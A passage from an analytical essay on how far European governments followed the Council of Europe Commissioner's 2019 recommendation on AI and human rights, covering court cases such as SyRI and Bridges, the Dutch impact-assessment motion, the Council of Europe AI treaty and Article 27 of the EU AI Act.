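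Lane compares 99 laws, guidelines and strategies that affect AI and takes a middle view. Some ethics texts explain in more detail than human rights law how to achieve transparency and accountability, for instance through audits or by making particular people responsible, so Lane thinks these texts can partly make up for unclear law. Almost all the binding texts concern privacy and data protection, leaving little specific guidance on rights such as health and education. Lane still puts human rights first, because states have agreed on them and because they come with an emphasis on accountability and remedies. This is probably the most sensible position in the debate, although it gives a company little help when two of the 99 texts contradict each other.

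### What two courts enforced in 2020

Defenders of ethics guidelines can reply to the campaigners that the Recommendation and the Toronto Declaration are voluntary too. Amnesty answers that the Declaration sets out responsibilities that states and companies already have. If so, a government that ignores such a text can still lose in court under the law it is based on. Two judgments from 2020 can be used to test this.

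The first concerned SyRI (System Risk Indication), which the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud. SyRI linked personal data from different agencies, including data on work, taxes, debts and housing, and flagged people for investigation. The government kept the risk model secret. A coalition of civil society groups sued in March 2018. Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, submitted a brief that also raised discrimination and the right to social security, but Lane notes that the court's findings were mainly about privacy.

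On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's private life, largely because outsiders could not check how the model worked. It also considered the principles of EU data protection law, such as transparency. The court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, the government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The case had taken nearly two years, and the legislation had been in force for more than five.

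The second case began in Cardiff, where South Wales Police were using cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges believed that the cameras had scanned him in the city centre in December 2017 and again at a protest in March 2018. He lost in the High Court in September 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on 11 August 2020.

He won on three points of law. The court found a breach of Article 8 because the police had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient under the Data Protection Act 2018, and that the force had breached its equality duty under the Equality Act 2010 by never properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details, citing commercial confidentiality, but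 the court held that the police still had to meet their own duty. This conclusion is close to the Recommendation's rule on secretive vendors.

Bridges lost on proportionality because the court considered the effect on him negligible and held that scanning other people too did not give that effect more weight. The ruling illustrates what critics mean when they call human rights too individualistic. Scanning a whole city's shoppers may change life there even if it hardly affects any one of them.

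After the judgment, the College of Policing issued national guidance on facial recognition in 2022, and South Wales Police resumed scanning crowds under new policies.

Amnesty's answer therefore holds for the rights themselves, because both courts enforced Article 8 against a public body without any special law on AI. It holds less well for procedures. Bridges could complain about a poor impact assessment because a data protection statute required one, and about the missing bias check because an equality statute did. In a country without such statutes, he would probably have had only Article 8 to rely on. Neither case imposed anything on a company, and the maker of the Cardiff software was able to keep information about it confidential.

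### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent critics have asked whose ethics people mean when they say "ethics". LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, prefer to talk about values, because values are plainly relative and people who use the word have to say whose they mean. The paper is about how researchers test AI systems, but the point also applies to guidelines. Human rights are somewhat less open to this objection because governments negotiated and ratified them, though critics who call them too Western are raising a version of the same question.

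*When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, objects to treating ethics as something developers can build in through checklists and impact assessments. It also argues that so many kinds of people now claim expertise in ethics that it is hard to tell whose guidance is credible. The worry about checklists also applies to human rights impact assessments, which a welfare office could fill in without much thought. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a polemic, accuses technology companies of typically hiring AI ethicists for "rubber-stamping their latest project" while refusing any change that would slow them down.

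Governments and companies are still writing voluntary texts. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. According to the same report, a safety group objected that the Call is too weak, which is hard to dispute given these omissions. The omissions may also help to explain why companies signed, since companies had refused to endorse the Toronto Declaration, which was far more specific about what they would have to do.

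## Who used the recommendation, and did governments follow it?

The main users of "Unboxing AI" were people working for the Council of Europe and campaigners trying to influence it. Governments took some of the steps it recommended, such as opening public registers of algorithms, but it is hard to find one that did so because Mijatović had asked. The EU rule that comes closest to her main demand, an impact assessment before a public body uses AI, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

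### Campaigners

The Recommendation got some publicity at first. The International Ombudsman Institute shared the text as news, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carried a summary. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center announced that its affiliate Nani Jansen Reventlow, one of Mijatović's two consultants, had contributed to the Council of Europe report. These notices show that specialists heard about the text, but not that anyone acted on it.

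ECNL responded most warmly to "Unboxing AI". It welcomed the separate section on freedom of assembly and association and the inclusion of outside experts in impact assessments. But ECNL had helped draft the recommendation, so it was partly praising its own proposals.

Access Now provides better evidence, because it used the Recommendation to argue for something else. In August 2019, Access Now and the Wikimedia Foundation commented on a Council of Europe expert committee's draft on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems. Access Now's *Experts are finished, politicians to deliver* (2019) explains that they wanted the committee to bring parts of the draft into line with the Council of Europe's other statements, in particular by adopting Mijatović's language. They asked for compulsory impact assessments of systems that public authorities use, with a meaningful review by an independent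 body. They also wanted the committee to distinguish these assessments, which are a state's obligation, from companies' due diligence.

The committee finished its text that November, and in April 2020 the Committee of Ministers adopted a recommendation that advises states to check that the way they buy, design and develop algorithmic systems respects human rights, and to consult the public regularly, especially vulnerable groups. Mijatović had asked for much the same. However, Access Now said its own comments mostly strengthened ideas already in the draft, so the overlap doesn't show that her wording influenced the recommendation.

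In June 2019, a few weeks after the Recommendation came out, Amnesty International published an essay on the first year of the Toronto Declaration. Amnesty welcomed new work on AI by the OECD and the UN's human rights office but didn't mention Commissioner Mijatović or the Council of Europe. This is only slight evidence that other campaigners overlooked her, since the essay was mainly about technology companies and she addressed governments.

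Little criticism of the Recommendation has been published, probably more because it received limited attention than because most people agreed with it. By comparison, even members of the group that wrote the EU guidelines publicly attacked them.

### Citations in the work on a treaty

In September 2019, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asked a new committee to examine whether AI needed a legal framework of its own. The resulting *Feasibility Study* (2020) concluded that existing law was not enough and led to negotiations on a treaty.

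The study cites "Unboxing AI" in two early footnotes. One cites Mijatović's broad description of AI as a set of sciences, theories and techniques, which two other Council of Europe bodies had also used. The other lists her text among earlier documents on how AI is changing people's lives. Neither credits her with an idea for the treaty.

*Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), an introduction to the study for general readers, has a short appendix entry on the Recommendation that lists its ten areas and mentions the checklist. The appendix comes from the study's fourth chapter, so that chapter presumably covers the Recommendation too. Leslie and colleagues work at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, but they wrote the introduction to support the Council of Europe's consultation. It is therefore weak evidence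 of how much attention scholars paid to the Recommendation on their own initiative.

The people preparing the treaty therefore knew the Recommendation and counted it among the organisation's standards, but this evidence does not establish that it changed the treaty.

### The Commissioner's own review

In May 2023, Mijatović published *Human rights by design*, the Council of Europe's follow-up review of what states had done. It is the fullest account available but hardly independent, since the same two consultants helped her with both texts. The review gives examples from particular countries but does not rate each of the 46 states. Mijatović also held a discussion with 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights structures.

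She concluded that states had acted on some of her advice, but not consistently. Most schemes for assessing AI were voluntary exercises for companies, and others covered only one sector or a few rights. Many referred to vague ethical principles instead of human rights law. For example, a 2022 Swedish study found that government agencies had some awareness that AI could discriminate, but their risk analyses looked at ethics and "questions of integrity" instead of systematically considering discrimination.

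To regulate companies, states relied "almost exclusively" on data protection law. Mijatović objected that such law does little for rights other than privacy and doesn't apply when a system uses no personal data. For example, a police force might use software that picks streets to patrol based on the number of crimes reported in each neighbourhood. The software may not process anyone's personal data, but the people who live on those streets will be stopped more often.

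By then, 21 of the 46 member states had prepared national plans on business and human rights, but few explicitly addressed AI. Luxembourg's did, but it seemed to depend on data protection law. Mijatović suspected that governments were waiting for the EU and the Council of Europe to finish their rules. She pointed out that in the meantime, states must protect people from abuses by companies.

Member states did worst on public consultation. The Recommendation had asked them to consult people about buying or deploying specific systems, and none appeared to have done so. Ireland did consult the public on its AI strategy, Malta on an ethics framework and Spain on a charter of digital rights. A town may have consulted people about a specific system without Mijatović hearing of it, but the practice can't have been common.

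Oversight was not much better. Spain was setting up a separate agency to supervise AI, while France and Finland had created ethics committees. Governments elsewhere tended to turn to data protection authorities, which can impose fines but, in her view, rarely have the expertise or mandate to deal with other rights.

A few people did obtain a remedy. In 2020, a court in Bologna found that a food-delivery company's algorithm for giving riders access to work was indirectly discriminatory, and complained that the company had not disclosed how it worked. Mijatović took the small number of such cases as a sign that many harms go unreported. She is probably right, though the number of cases can't show how many harms there were.

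Governments made the most progress on transparency. Helsinki and Amsterdam opened public registers of their AI systems in September 2020, and Utrecht, The Hague and Rotterdam followed. The United Kingdom adopted a transparency standard for public-sector algorithms in 2021, and new Greek legislation required public bodies to keep a register of systems that make decisions. Mijatović called the city registers good practice but didn't claim credit for them. Residents can use a register to find out which algorithms their city uses and what for, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone checked an algorithm's effect on their rights before the city bought it.

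Mijatović responded to these findings by expanding her recommendations. She still wanted assessments to be compulsory and public, and now specified that they should happen both before and after a system goes into use. She also wanted courts and regulators to have the power to halt systems, delete datasets and destroy systems that resulted from unlawful data processing.

### The Dutch duty that stayed a motion

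The review's most impressive example of a government following the advice is mistaken. Mijatović wrote that in 2022 the Netherlands became the first member state to make human rights impact assessments mandatory for public institutions and to require them to publish the results. The review supported this with links to a parliamentary motion and a news item about it.

In *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2022), Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz asked the Dutch government to require an assessment before anyone uses algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to require publication where possible. The lower house adopted the motion on 5 April 2022, according to ECNL's *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI* (2022). But a motion is only a request, and parliament would have had to pass a law to create a general legal duty.

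More than three years later, the Dutch government still did not require all public bodies to assess the human rights impact of their algorithms. State Secretary E. van Marum set out the policy in a letter to the Dutch Senate on 18 December 2025, *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (Eerste Kamer, 2025). Central government had agreed in 2022 to examine the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems. Beyond that, the ministry "recommends" an assessment and encourages public bodies to publish it in the national register of algorithms. Van Marum was exploring whether to make assessments "more binding" for specific types of algorithm and promised the Senate an answer before the end of 2026.

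The motion does not mention the Commissioner. It started from an assessment tool, known by its Dutch initials as IAMA, that Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021. The political pressure came from a domestic scandal in which the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, most of them from minority backgrounds, of childcare benefit fraud. ECNL presented the motion as a way to prevent a repeat. The scandal probably mattered far more than the Commissioner's advice.

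IAMA works much like the assessment in "Unboxing AI". Officials first write down why they want the algorithm and what they expect it to achieve. Next, they examine the data and technical design, then how staff will use the output and whether someone can overrule it. Alongside these steps, they work out which human rights the system affects, how seriously, and how to prevent or reduce the harm.

The government has kept promoting the tool. It ran pilot projects, according to the OECD's *Pilots for the Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms* (2025), and in February 2026 it released a simpler version, described in Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026). It has been just as reluctant to make a related test for institutional discrimination compulsory. About 40 public bodies had used that test in six months, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. Pieter Heerma,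 the home affairs minister, argued that the test was too new and that making it compulsory could weaken its effect. His argument has some merit, given the usual worry about checklists, but an agency that doesn't want to find discrimination can skip a voluntary test.

In an interim judgment in August 2025, a court ordered an HRIA of the system that the Dutch foreign ministry uses to allocate short-stay visas, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights*. A court can therefore require an assessment without a general statutory duty, but someone has to sue first.

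### The AI treaty

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Unlike the Recommendation, it will bind every state that ratifies it, once it enters into force.

Article 16 of the treaty requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must apply these measures repeatedly over a system's life, and must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Mijatović's scheme has the same basic logic, but the treaty leaves the form of the assessment to each state. It doesn't require outside review or publication of the results, and it doesn't prohibit buying from secretive vendors.

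The treaty also lets parties choose whether to apply its principles directly to private actors, such as companies, or address the risks in some other suitable way. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three parties' choices. Norway will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

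The treaty is not yet in force. Albania became its 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but signing only signals an intention to ratify. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to a separate Council of Europe notice (2026), and as of 23 October was the only signatory to have done so.

The treaty can enter into force only at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories, including three member states, ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not enter into force before April 2027.

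### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act is the closest thing in EU law to the assessment Mijatović wanted. Before first using a high-risk AI system, a public body must describe how it will use the system, whom the system may affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the body will do if that harm occurs. Private companies that provide public services must do the same.

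It also applies to banks that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, and to insurers that use AI to assess risk and set prices for life and health cover. Here the EU went further than Mijatović, whose detailed scheme covered only public authorities.

In most other respects it is weaker, as the table shows.

| | The Recommendation | AI treaty | Article 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who assesses | Public authorities | Each state decides | Public bodies, providers of public services, some banks and insurers |
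| Which systems | All AI that public authorities use | AI that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, with exceptions such as national security | Most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk |
| Outside review | Required | Not specified | Not required, but a regulator receives the results |
| Publication | Full results | Not specified | Public authorities register a summary, with exceptions for areas such as policing |
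| If the risk is too great | Do not use the system | States consider a moratorium or ban on some uses | No rule in Article 27, but Article 26 requires users to suspend systems that present certain risks |
| Status in late 2026 | Published, not binding | Not in force | Law, but not yet applicable |

When ECNL welcomed the Dutch motion in 2022, it called on EU states to make assessments compulsory in the AI Act for every AI system, whatever its level of risk, and wanted the findings on impact to be public in every case. It supported this by citing the Dutch example, not the Recommendation it had helped to write.

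Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, and Van Marum was counting on that date when he wrote to the Dutch Senate. In July, the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits. Legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities to enforce the rules. A system of a type already on the market by the new date also gets a grace period, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Mijatović, by contrast, had wanted authorities to assess the systems they were already using.

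The amending law also changed the assessment, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An organisation that has already covered a point in its data protection impact assessment may now refer to that document or copy the relevant part. The European Commission's AI Office must produce a questionnaire that allows for this.

This saves duplicate work, and organisations must still examine whatever the data protection check leaves out. But it may encourage them to treat human rights in AI as mostly a matter of personal data, a habit Mijatović criticised in 2023. For example, a welfare office short of time could reuse its privacy analysis and write very little about discrimination.

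### Writing rules and applying them

In May 2025, before the postponement, Michael O'Flaherty, Mijatović's successor, brought together experts on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe's summary describes Europe's rules as very promising and the assessments required of some AI users as "crucial". It describes the main challenge as now being to interpret and apply existing rules rather than write new ones. As evidence, it cites unnamed "recent research" and the many companies that fail to report systematic measures against AI risks.

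The Dutch experience only partly supports this view. Officials there have had a usable assessment tool since 2021, so a lack of guidance can't be the main reason assessments are still not routine. They have had no general legal duty to use the tool. The postponement of Article 27 also makes it harder to separate writing rules from applying them, because the EU changed its law partly on the grounds that nobody was ready to apply it.
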